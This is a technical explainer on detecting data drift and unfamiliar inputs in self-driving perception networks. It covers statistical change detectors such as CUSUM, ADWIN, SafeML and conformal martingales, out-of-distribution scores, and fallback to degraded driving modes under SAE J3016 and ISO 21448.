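# Detecting drift in self-driving perception and falling back to safer driving modes

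## Drift, unfamiliar inputs and degraded driving modes

A self-driving car perceives its surroundings with perception networks, which are neural networks that identify objects, lanes and free space from camera images, laser scans or radar returns. Engineers train these networks on recorded drives and can establish their accuracy only on roads that resemble the recordings. On other roads, a network still produces an output for every frame, often with high confidence. A monitor is a component that checks the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs while the car drives and raises an alarm when they look wrong. The alarm alone doesn't change how the car drives, so developers link it to degraded modes, which are defined ways of driving with less capability or more caution. The car might cap its speed, leave the motorway, ask a human a question or stop.

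For example, a driverless taxi might enter a fog bank at 72 km/h (20 metres per second). A lorry has broken down 140 metres ahead, and the camera network, which was trained mostly on clear days, misses it. The fog has lowered the contrast in the images, and the network's internal activity has moved away from the values it took in training. A monitor condenses this shift into a score and raises an alarm once the score has stayed above a threshold for enough frames. A rule then assigns the driving mode, in this case braking to a stop at 4 m/s², which takes 50 metres from that speed. If the alarm comes two seconds into the fog, the taxi has 100 metres left and stops 50 metres short of the lorry. If it comes after five seconds, 40 metres remain and the taxi hits the lorry at about 32 km/h.

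The detection delay is the time from the start of the change to the alarm, which is two seconds in the good case and five in the bad one. The lead time is the time from the alarm to the moment harm would occur without a response, which is five seconds in the good case and two in the bad one. These figures are invented. Both alarms in the example were correct, so a test that only counted correct alarms would score them the same.

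### Three ways for the data to change

Let x stand for what the sensors deliver and y for the correct answer, say an image and the objects really present in it. Training data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each such pair. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is for a given input.

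Fog causes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y|x), stays the same. The images turn grey, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also lists causes other than weather: faults in the car itself, such as a blurred camera or a worn mounting that vibrates; training sets that over-represent some conditions; and use in the wrong place, such as when somebody imports a car designed for US roads into the UK.

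In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a network trained on suburban roads is deployed in a student town with ten times as many cyclists. The cyclists look the same as before, but the network has learned that they are rare and may classify ambiguous shapes as something more common. Hodge and colleagues also use the term for the arrival of an entirely new class, which on the road could be the first electric scooters.

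Concept drift in the strict sense is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now has a different correct answer. Suppose a country lowers its default speed limit in towns from 50 to 30 km/h. A street without a speed sign looks the same as before, but a network that infers the limit from the street's appearance is now wrong. No monitor that examines images alone can detect this, because the images haven't changed. Methods that track a network's error rate would detect it, but as Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, they need prompt feedback on whether each prediction was right. A moving car rarely gets such feedback. Comparing input distributions doesn't require it, but causes false alarms when the inputs change and the network still performs well.

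The three types of drift overlap in practice. Thick fog changes P(x), but it also changes P(y|x), because a faint grey patch that was nearly always a shadow in clear weather may well be a pedestrian in fog.

Terms for drift are used inconsistently. Bayram and colleagues, surveying machine learning in general, use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y). They found that papers call a change in the inputs alone virtual drift, sampling shift or temporary drift, among other names, and use "concept shift" for either a change in P(y|x) or any sudden change. Automotive papers often call all of these concept drift. An experiment on "concept drift" that adds synthetic fog to images therefore tests covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone, and its results are not evidence about streets where the correct answer for the same input has changed.

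### A changed stream and a single strange frame

Drift is a lasting change in the data a deployed network receives, compared with its training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input unlike the training data, such as a mattress lying in the road. Bayram and colleagues report a formal definition of drift, which requires the distribution P(x, y) to differ between time t and a later time t + w. They note that some researchers also require the new distribution to persist for at least two time points, which excludes momentary outliers and noise.

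A car's monitor can detect drift with a statistical test over many frames, which take time to collect. It can't wait that long when an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress, is in the road, so it has to judge the object from one frame or a handful, and single-frame scores are noisy.

Drift also follows different patterns over time. It is sudden when a car enters a fog bank, and gradual when winter comes, with snowy days scattered among dry ones until they dominate. It is incremental when haze builds up on a camera lens, with no clear boundary between the old state and the new, and recurring when night falls. A monitor that compares the last minute with the minute before it would detect the fog bank but miss the haze building up on the lens.

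### Inside the design domain, outside what the network learned

Developers limit the conditions in which a driving system may operate. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the industry as J3016, calls the conditions a system is specifically designed for its operational design domain (ODD). These include weather, geography, time of day and road features. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

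Parts of an ODD's boundary move during a drive. Another example in J3016 is a motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. Over a short stretch of worn paint, it continues by using a digital map or following the car ahead. If the lines stay hidden for longer, it prompts the human to take over. Whether the system has crossed the limit therefore depends partly on its assessment of itself, and the fog taxi has to make the same assessment about visibility.

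Staying inside the ODD does not guarantee familiar inputs either. Hodge and colleagues draw this as nested regions. W is everything the system could meet in the world. C, inside it, is the ODD. M is the part the trained model covers, and it fits C imperfectly. They illustrate the gaps with a network that recognises traffic signs in a car for the European market:

- A Chinese sign lies outside C altogether.
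- A rare European sign with only a few training images lies inside C but outside M, because the data were too thin.
- A sign can also fall into a hole within M, which they label B. The developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model happened not to learn that sign.

These gaps need different monitors. A map or a visibility sensor can often detect that the car has left C. Detecting the rare sign requires comparing the input with the training data. That comparison may not help with a hole of type B, where the input can look much like the training data and the network's answer is still wrong, so the monitor has to examine the network's output. Light fog that is within the permitted visibility but scarce in the recordings is the same kind of gap as the rare sign, and a car that checked only its ODD would drive into it without raising an alarm.

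### Who responds, and how

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels by who does which part of the driving. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance: the system steers, controls speed or does both, and a human supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its ODD while a person stays ready to take over. Levels 4 and 5 don't need a person to be ready, and only Level 5 has no ODD limit.

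Fallback is the response when the system can no longer drive normally, either because something relevant has failed or because the car is leaving its ODD. In a car with driver assistance, the driver resumes the whole task at once, so a monitor's alarm only warns someone who should already be watching. A Level 3 system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. In the fog example, five seconds at 20 metres per second takes the car 100 metres, which uses up the early alarm's entire lead time while the car is driven by a network that cannot detect the lorry. The system can slow the car during the handover, as it does in one of SAE International's examples, where a radar fails.

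A driverless car has to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Engineers call the driving that leads there a minimal risk manoeuvre. The 2021 edition has no separate entry for that term, but it describes several options, including stopping in the current lane, moving out of traffic onto the shoulder and returning to the depot. The car may also limit its speed during fallback, which is known as "limp-home mode". The choice can follow what J3016 calls a degraded mode strategy, which weighs the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. Stopping in place is not always safe, because a taxi stopped in fog can be as much of a hazard to other traffic as a broken-down lorry.

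Level 4 differs from Level 3 in guaranteeing that the car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. An interview in SAE's magazine, *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2021), describes a car that pulls onto the shoulder by itself when it can, but might fail on a bridge that has no shoulder. That car is still Level 3 because it can't always reach a minimal risk condition. According to the current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), Level 3 needs a human to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction, while Level 4 does not need one to mitigate risk.

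A driverless car can still get help through remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers a question or confirms a choice but does not steer. J3016 gives the example of a car that stops for an object that looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car was right to stop given what it could perceive, and the assistant kept the false alarm from delaying it further. This works when the car has already stopped or has time to stop, so it would not have helped the taxi.

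### Hazards without a fault

A perception network that misreads a rare sign within its ODD fits neither of J3016's triggers for fallback very well, because the car has not left its domain and the network is working as trained. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), addresses this kind of hazard. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers dangerous behaviour that comes from performance limits or from the intended function itself, while the older ISO 26262 series deals with system failures. Duplicate hardware, the usual remedy for faults, does not remove these limits. The software company itemis notes that a second camera of the same type protects against a camera breaking down but shares any weakness in what such cameras can see.

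ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a clear day on a mapped road | Area 2: dense fog, which the developers have listed and tested |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a carnival float parked in a side street | Area 3: a life-size stop sign on a poster on the back of a bus, before anybody had thought of it |

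Area 3 contains the unknown-unsafe situations, which lead to harm and which the developers have not identified. Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a guide from a maker of simulation software, gives priority to discovering unknown hazards. Once developers know about a hazard, they can address it with a design change or a rule.

Monitors are attractive because they might cover some of Area 3 before anybody has discovered what is in it. But "unknown" in ISO 21448 means unknown to the developers, while "out-of-distribution" means unlike the network's training data, and a situation can be one without being the other. Every developer knows about fog, but it is out-of-distribution for a network that has hardly seen any. The stop sign on the bus surprises the developers even though it is an ordinary stop sign to the network, so a monitor that looks for unfamiliar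 inputs may not flag it while the car brakes hard on a motorway.

Testing is also difficult because researchers know about a hazard as soon as they choose it for an experiment. The best they can do is withhold it from whoever designs and tunes the monitor. An experiment that skips this step measures performance in Area 2.

### Two meanings of graceful degradation

*Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) gives two meanings for "graceful degradation", a phrase often used for what should happen after an alarm. In general engineering, it describes a system that stays resilient when parts of it stop working. In machine learning, it means keeping the drop in a model's performance as small as possible as the data move away from the training distribution. Dymond calls an approach passive if the model does this without outside help, for instance by giving accurate uncertainty estimates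 or a coarser label ("vehicle" instead of "ambulance"). In active approaches, the model is updated or retrained once it encounters data it is uncertain about.

In the engineering tradition, graceful degradation is a written rule that assigns a degraded mode to each alarm. The taxi's rule might be to slow to 50 km/h at the first visibility alarm, leave the main road at the second, and stop on the shoulder if the cameras and the laser scanner disagree about free space. A network that is graceful only in the machine-learning sense could go from finding 95 of every 100 pedestrians to finding 80, rather than 20, as fog thickens, but the car would continue at 72 km/h because no rule connects the loss to its speed. The two approaches can work together, since a monitor can use a reliable uncertainty estimate as one of its signals. However, Dymond's main worry about models on unfamiliar data is that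 they tend to be wrong and over-confident at the same time. In that case, the uncertainty estimate would not alert the monitor when a degraded mode is needed.

A written rule also depends on someone naming the alarms in advance. An alarm such as "low visibility" has an obvious response, but in an unknown-unsafe situation a monitor can report only that something is unfamiliar or inconsistent, so whoever writes the rule has to choose a response without knowing what the danger will be.

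## Detecting change over many frames

The fog taxi's monitor raised its alarm once a score had stayed above a threshold for enough frames. Long before self-driving cars existed, statisticians were working out how many observations are enough, largely for quality control in factories. Their tests take one number per frame, such as the distance between the network's internal activity and its average in training, and combine the numbers as they arrive. A run of mildly odd frames therefore affects the result much more than a single odd frame does.

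### Adding up the evidence

The classic test is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. It needs two probability densities for the score x: f₀ for normal driving and f₁ for driving after the change. For each frame, it computes the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

which is positive if the score is more likely after the change and negative if it is more likely in normal driving. The test adds this value to a running total that can't fall below zero,

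Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

and raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold b.

Suppose the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in clear weather, and fog moves the mean to 2. Then ℓ(x) = 2x − 2. Five frames with scores of 0.1, −0.4, 2.5, 1.8 and 2.2 contribute −1.8, −2.8, 3.0, 1.6 and 2.4, so the running total is 0, 0, 3.0, 4.6, 7.0. With a threshold of 5, the alarm sounds on the fifth frame, the third in fog. Without the floor at zero, an hour of clear driving would build up a large negative total that scores from foggy frames would have to cancel first.

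CUSUM can detect changes that are too small to see in a plot of the data. In one such case, from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), the mean of a stream rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at sample 500, and CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raises an alarm 60 samples later. A threshold of 1 would detect the change sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at sample 112.

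The Page-Hinkley test is a relative of CUSUM that doesn't require f₁. It adds up how far each score exceeds the running mean x̄ᵢ of all scores so far, minus a small tolerance δ:

mₙ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ), summed over i = 1 to n

The test raises an alarm when mₙ has risen more than λ above its lowest value so far. The developer chooses only δ and λ. Because the running mean follows slow changes, the test can miss haze that builds up on a lens over weeks, unless the developer replaces the running mean with a fixed one from the training data.

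### How much delay a quiet monitor costs

A higher threshold reduces false alarms and delays the real ones. The statistician Gary Lorden worked out the terms of this trade in 1971. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts, he measured false alarms by the average time until one occurs when nothing has changed, and delay by its expected value in the worst case. He then proved that, as false alarms become very rare, no test has a shorter delay than CUSUM to a first approximation. If γ is the average number of samples between false alarms, the threshold and the delay are approximately

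b = ln γ
delay in samples ≈ ln γ / D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀, which is the average of ℓ(x) after the change. Each sample after the change therefore adds D on average to the total evidence, which must reach b. For a normally distributed score whose mean shifts by d standard deviations, D = d²/2.

A monitor that receives 10 samples a second and is allowed one false alarm per 1,000 hours has γ = 36 million, which gives a threshold of about 17.4. A shift of half a standard deviation adds an average of 0.125 per sample to the test statistic, so detection takes about 139 samples, or 14 seconds. A shift of two standard deviations adds an average of 2 per sample, so detection takes about 0.9 seconds.

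| One false alarm per | Threshold | Delay, shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Delay, shift of 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10.5 | 8.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 10 hours | 12.8 | 10.2 s | 0.6 s |
| 1,000 hours | 17.4 | 13.9 s | 0.9 s |

Accepting a thousand times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only 40%, because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ. Doubling the shift cuts the delay by 75%, so a developer who wants earlier alarms gains far more from a score that reacts strongly to fog than from a lower threshold. With the weak score, the taxi in fog would travel 280 metres before the alarm, twice the distance to the lorry.

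These delays are optimistic for a car. The formula is an approximation for large thresholds, and it assumes that the developer knows both distributions, but nobody knows f₁ for an unknown-unsafe situation. Xie and colleagues describe a variant that tries a family of possible f₁ and keeps the one that fits best. This variant generally can't update its total with one addition per frame, so developers restrict it to a recent window of frames.

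The formula also assumes that samples are independent, but successive video frames are not. Images taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, and a harmless oddity such as a lorry's chrome tank appears in dozens of frames in a row. In the extreme case, if the ten frames in each second were exact copies, a CUSUM tuned to the larger shift would count the same score ten times, and any second with a score above 1.87 would push it over the threshold of 17.4. Scores that high occur in about 3% of seconds in normal driving, so the monitor would raise a false alarm about every half minute instead of every 1,000 hours.

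Real frames fall somewhere between copies and independent samples. Xie and colleagues also present a version of CUSUM for dependent data. It uses the probability of each score given all the earlier ones, so a repeated frame adds little. D in the delay formula then becomes the new information per frame, which is smaller. But the developer needs a model of how each score depends on earlier ones, both before and after the change. Without one, the developer can measure the false-alarm rate only by running the monitor on many hours of recorded driving.

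### A window that sets its own length

A monitor can also compare recent scores with slightly older ones. If it uses a short window of scores, it can detect a sudden change, such as entering a fog bank, but will miss a gradual one, such as haze building up on the lens. Instead of using a fixed window, ADWIN (adaptive windowing) lengthens the window while the scores are stable and shortens it when they change.

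The method works on values between 0 and 1. After each new value, it considers ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁, and compares the two averages. If they differ by at least

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

it reports a change and drops the older part. Here δ sets how readily the test reports a change when there is none. Checking every possible cut would be slow, so implementations group old values into blocks and check only the cuts between blocks.

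With δ = 0.002 and a minute of data at 10 frames a second, the average over the last ten seconds has to differ from the earlier average by 0.29 before ADWIN reacts. After an hour without a cut, it can detect a difference as small as 0.03 between the first and second half-hours. It can therefore detect both slow and fast changes, but a fast change has to be large.

ADWIN compares new data only with the car's own recent past. If a car starts its trip in fog, the window has no clear-weather data to compare with. If fog sets in during a drive, ADWIN raises no further alarm once it has dropped the clear part of the drive from the window, for as long as the fog lasts. A developer has to keep a fixed sample of the training data on board to check whether the road still resembles it.

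### Comparing a batch of frames with the training data

Two-sample tests do this. They take a batch of recent frames and a stored reference sample and measure how different the two distributions are. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test handles one feature at a time, for instance the activity of a single unit in the perception network. Let F(z) be the share of reference frames in which the feature is at most z, and G(z) the same share for the recent batch. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

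KS = max over z of |F(z) − G(z)|

For 100 recent frames and 10,000 reference frames, a gap of 0.14 is significant at the usual 5% level. At 10 frames a second, a batch takes ten seconds to fill, so a test at that level would raise a false alarm every 200 seconds on average, which is too often to be useful in a car. Limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 hours requires a threshold of about 0.26. A shift of half a standard deviation produces a true gap of only 0.20, so a test on a ten-second batch will miss it more often than not. A shift of two standard deviations produces a gap of 0.68 and is easy to detect. Testing each of a network's hundreds of features separately also multiplies the chances of a false alarm.

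Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole feature vectors at once. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that is close to 1 for two similar vectors and close to 0 for two very different ones. For n recent vectors xᵢ and n reference vectors yᵢ, the estimate is

MMD = 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ [ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ) ], summed over all i ≠ j

In words, it is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them. If both groups come from the same distribution, the terms cancel, leaving a result near zero. Xie and colleagues describe a running version that compares the latest block of frames with several reference blocks, averages the results and divides by their standard deviation. It raises an alarm when this value exceeds a threshold. Successive blocks overlap and so share some evidence, but unlike CUSUM, this method doesn't otherwise accumulate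 evidence from one block to the next.

In *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, Bruin (2025) compared simple distances between feature vectors with distribution measures such as MMD on eight years of Amazon reviews. The simple distances were more sensitive, signalling change an average of 87 days before performance dropped. The distribution measures often lagged but gave fewer false positives. Warnings months ahead help a company decide when to retrain a network rather than when a car should brake.

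### SafeML on driving data

SafeML is the best-known attempt to build a safety monitor from two-sample distances. During training, it stores the cumulative curve F of each feature for each class. On the road, it collects new inputs in a buffer, sorts them by the class the network assigned and measures the distance between their curves and the stored ones. If the distance is small, the monitor accepts the network's output. If it is slightly too large, the monitor collects more data, and if it is far too large, the car requests human input or takes another predefined action.

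The method offers a choice of distances between the two curves:

- Kolmogorov-Smirnov takes the largest gap.
- Kuiper adds the largest gap above to the largest gap below.
- Cramér-von Mises sums the squared gaps along the whole curve.
- Anderson-Darling does the same but gives more weight to the tails.
- Wasserstein measures the area between the curves.

*SafeML*, by Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, reported a preliminary correlation between such distances and a classifier's decisions. *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, by Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, tested the method on nuImages, a collection of 93,000 annotated street scenes. The researchers cut out the labelled objects, trained a network to sort them into 23 classes and measured the distance between training and test images for each class. Accuracy averaged 91%. Road barriers had the lowest accuracy, 76%,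 and an unusually large distance, which the researchers attributed to how varied barriers look. The result shows that the distance is larger for classes the network classifies less accurately. But the training and test images came from the same collection, so the study did not test whether the distance would grow soon enough to give warning when a car drives into fog. The code was also too slow to run in real time.

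In *Keep your Distance* (2022), Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator to study how to choose the buffer size and threshold. They calculated that the test needed 91 samples and added a margin to reach 120, which took four seconds to collect at 30 frames a second. With their simplest classifier, the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.019 for correct outputs and 0.083 for wrong ones. That gap is wide, but the classifier apparently classified driving styles as safe, moderate or dangerous rather than interpreting camera images. They also tested their alarms only on batches that were at least 80% correct or entirely wrong. Even without the batches in between, the balance of true to false alarms was much worse for the dangerous driving style than for the moderate one. The 91-sample calculation also treats frames a thirtieth of a second apart as independent.

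Farhad and colleagues ran a second test on German traffic signs. Their network was 99.73% accurate, which left too few mistakes to study, so they removed one type of sign from its training data, which lowered accuracy to 97.5%. The distances then completely separated right answers from wrong ones. Most of the wrong answers were images of the missing sign, though, so the test mainly showed that SafeML can detect a sign the network was never trained on.

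Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, connected SafeML to a driving mode in a simulated platoon, a line of closely spaced vehicles. To avoid waiting for a buffer to fill, they treated the pixels of a single image as the sample and compared them with training images of whichever sign the network had reported. Without SafeML, the safety model could rate a vehicle "fully safe" after the network misread a speed limit. When SafeML raised a flag, the most likely state became a critical perception failure, with a probability of 54% in most cases, and the vehicle fell back to ordinary adaptive cruise control. SafeML flagged eight of the ten worked cases they published, but the network had read the sign correctly in two of those eight. The study demonstrates how an alarm can trigger a response, but it gives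 little evidence of how often the alarm would be right because it reports no detection rate for a full test set.

### Betting against the training data

Most of these tests need either a known f₁ or a hand-tuned threshold. Conformal test martingales need neither, and their limit on false alarms holds for any distribution of scores. The monitor first compares each new frame's score with the scores of a calibration set of familiar frames. The frame's p-value is the share of calibration frames that score at least as high. P-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the road still resembles the calibration data, but unfamiliar frames produce small p-values.

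The monitor then places imaginary bets that p-values will be small. It starts with a stake of 1 and, in one simple scheme, multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each frame. On familiar data this factor averages 1, so the stake isn't expected to grow, but a run of small p-values makes it grow quickly. Ville's inequality guarantees that, on familiar data, the chance of the stake ever reaching c times its starting value is at most 1/c. If the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the drive. Even if every p-value were zero, the stake would take 12 frames to reach 100.

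Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the idea to emergency braking in CARLA. A car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away, while a network estimated the distance from camera images. They trained the network with rain settings from 0 to 20 on a scale of 0 to 100, then let the rain rise past 20 in 92 of 200 runs. In one of these 92 runs, the network's error grew to almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

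They found that the guarantee fails on successive video frames because the frames are correlated, so the stake keeps growing even when the road is familiar. They tried two monitors to address this. One uses a generative network to produce several reconstructions of each frame, bets on those and passes the result to a CUSUM test. The other bets only on a short window of recent frames. Across all settings, the monitors detected all 92 runs with heavy rain and raised at most two false alarms in the 108 others. Average detection delays ranged from 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to about 1 second.

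This is one of the better results for a test over many frames, but it covers very little driving. If all 108 familiar runs lasted about seven seconds, like the one the paper describes in detail, they total about 13 minutes. Zero false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate as high as one every four or five minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose thresholds to keep the delay below 25 frames, and they mention no separate set of runs for choosing them. They had picked rain as a hazard in advance. The slowest version of the reconstruction monitor took 75 milliseconds per frame, but frames arrived every 50 milliseconds.

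### The same input with a different answer

All the monitors described so far examine only inputs or quantities computed from them, so they miss strict concept drift, such as a new speed limit on a street without signs. Suppose, similarly, that a police officer at a junction holds up a hand to stop traffic while the light is green. A network that decides whether the car may proceed receives a small image cropped around the traffic light. The image looks like thousands of green lights in the training data for which the correct answer was "go", but the correct answer is now "stop".

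However good the monitor is, its alarm is a function of the inputs x₁ to xₙ, so if their distribution stays the same, the probability of an alarm does too. Any alarm is then a coincidence, and in Lorden's formula D is zero and the delay is infinite. The network's confidence doesn't help, because the network computes it from the same image.

Whether a change counts as concept drift depends on what the monitor receives, though. If it gets the full camera image, the officer is part of x, and a raised hand in the middle of a junction may look unfamiliar enough to trigger an alarm. The change is then partly a covariate shift. More inputs can make some concept drift visible, as a map update would for a new default speed limit, but they can't help if nothing the car receives reflects the change.

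### Tests that need the right answer

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) is the simplest of the tests that track a network's error rate. After n predictions, it computes the error rate pₙ and its standard deviation sₙ = √( pₙ(1 − pₙ)/n ), and stores their values as p_min and s_min whenever pₙ + sₙ reaches a new low. It issues a warning when pₙ + sₙ reaches p_min + 2·s_min and reports drift at p_min + 3·s_min. If a network has made 50 errors in 1,000 predictions and pₙ + sₙ is at its lowest so far, DDM reports drift after 14 consecutive errors, which take 1.4 seconds at 10 frames a second.

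The 1.4-second figure assumes prompt feedback on whether the network's outputs are correct. A moving car rarely gets this feedback, and if it could work out the correct answers itself, it wouldn't need the network. Developers therefore rely on tests of the input, even though these raise false alarms over harmless changes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, suggest checking whether a change was harmless by reproducing the observed shift on stored, labelled data and measuring its effect on the model. They tested this method on datasets with simulated faults and on a model that predicts which customers will leave. For a car, it would be a way to analyse an alarm after the drive.

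Recent work tries to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones with as few labels as possible. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two conformal martingales side by side. One uses only inputs, while the other also uses labels and adjusts to mild covariate shifts by reweighting its calibration data. If only the label-based martingale grows, the likely cause is concept drift. If both grow, the inputs have shifted too far for the reweighting to compensate. In tests on medical-spending data, the input-only martingale stayed low during a concept shift while the label-based one raised an alarm. On small images, slight changes in brightness triggered an ordinary martingale, but the reweighted one raised no alarm until the corruption was severe.

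Prinster and colleagues' method detected concept shifts after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations on three datasets, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for an earlier method that tracks errors directly. None of the data came from driving, but at ten labelled frames a second, their method's delays would be 12 to 19 seconds. The theory requires that the next observation doesn't depend on the order of the earlier ones, a condition they added in a later correction. Video breaks this condition because the next frame resembles the last one far more than it resembles one from a minute ago.

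*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only a few true labels in each round. A second model labels many inputs, and the monitor uses the true labels to estimate and subtract that model's bias. It raises an alarm when the average error since the start, minus a margin for uncertainty, exceeds the error in normal conditions by more than a set tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the second model is.

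However, the average since the start reacts too slowly for sudden danger. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and after an hour of normal driving the error rate jumps by 50 points. The average takes 400 seconds to cross the limit, even if every error is known. Restarting the average often would shorten the delay, but a car in traffic still has no true labels, so the method is better suited to a company that pays people to check a sample of each day's recordings.

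Other researchers use no labels. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train an estimator to predict the model's error, then monitor that prediction instead of the true error. This method could run in a car. Zhang and colleagues object that the guarantees of label-free methods depend on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, which are hard to validate, and that such methods typically need many samples. An estimator given the same cropped image as the network would also predict a low error for the green light, whatever the officer is signalling.

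## Detecting a single unfamiliar scene

The tests over many frames need a score for each frame. To detect a single unfamiliar scene, such as a mattress in the road, the monitor has to rely on one or a few of these scores. It can compute a score from the perception network's outputs, from the network's internal activity, or with the help of a second model.

### Scores from the network's outputs

A network that sorts images into classes computes a number for each class k, called a logit and written fₖ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

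pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The classic score, maximum softmax probability, is one minus the largest of these:

s = 1 − max pₖ

Using the network's own probabilities to flag an unfamiliar scene takes almost no extra computation, because the network produces them anyway. However, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), which introduced a benchmark of unusual road scenes, points out that networks tend to be overconfident about objects that were not in their training data.

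Softmax contributes to this by discarding the overall size of the logits. Suppose a network knows only cars, roads and bins. A familiar car produces logits of 10, 6 and 5, and an overturned trailer produces 5, 1 and 0. The trailer gives the network much less evidence for any class, but the differences between the logits are the same, so the network reports "car" with a probability of 97.6% both times. The energy score keeps the size:

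s = −ln Σₖ exp(fₖ)

The score is −10.0 for the car and −5.0 for the trailer. A higher score means the object is less familiar, so a threshold of −7 would separate the two. The max-logit score is a simpler variant that uses only the largest logit, with its sign reversed.

Neither score helps if an unfamiliar object produces a large logit for the wrong class. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) show a lidar network that labels an armchair on the road as "road". They attribute the weak results of fixed scores on lidar data to class imbalance. Most laser points come from roads and buildings and very few from bicycles, so the network is biased toward the common classes. To correct for this, they multiply the energy by a learned weight that depends on how the logits compare with the patterns typical of each class.

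### Distance from the training data

Let z be the feature vector of an image or image patch, meaning the list of the network's internal activations for it. The Mahalanobis distance compares z with the mean μ_c of each class c in the training data:

s = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ_c describes how much the features vary within the class, so a deviation raises the score s more in a feature that hardly varied in training. With a single feature, s is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. The formula treats each class as one oval cloud of points. If cars by day and cars by night form two clouds, an unfamiliar object whose features fall between them gets a low score because it lies close to the overall mean.

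Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by comparing z with stored training vectors zᵢ:

s = min over i of ‖z − zᵢ‖

Searching millions of vectors for every patch would take too long. PixOOD, one of the leading methods, therefore condenses them into 1,000 typical vectors per class. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* that the method pairs the distance to the nearest typical vector with the logit for that class, and flags a patch if the pair would be unusual for every known class.

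Both distances depend on which layer of the network supplies z. In tests on a 24-layer vision network, *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) got the best results from layers 16 and 21. Early layers captured too little about what objects are, and the last layer was less informative. Distances also react to harmless changes, such as a wet road that the network still recognises correctly.

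### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a second network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Developers train it only on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. For an image x with n pixels and its reconstruction x̂, the score is the average squared error:

s = ‖x − x̂‖² / n

The autoencoder can miss unfamiliar objects and flag familiar ones. It may rebuild a mattress quite well, because a mattress consists of edges and plain surfaces like many other things, and it may blur familiar but intricate textures such as leaves or cobblestones. Some methods for driving instead rebuild the scene from the perception network's labels. If the network has labelled the mattress as "road", the rebuilt image shows asphalt there, and the difference from the camera image exposes the error. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution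 Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, object that this is slow because it requires labelling, rebuilding and comparing each frame.

### Disagreement between networks

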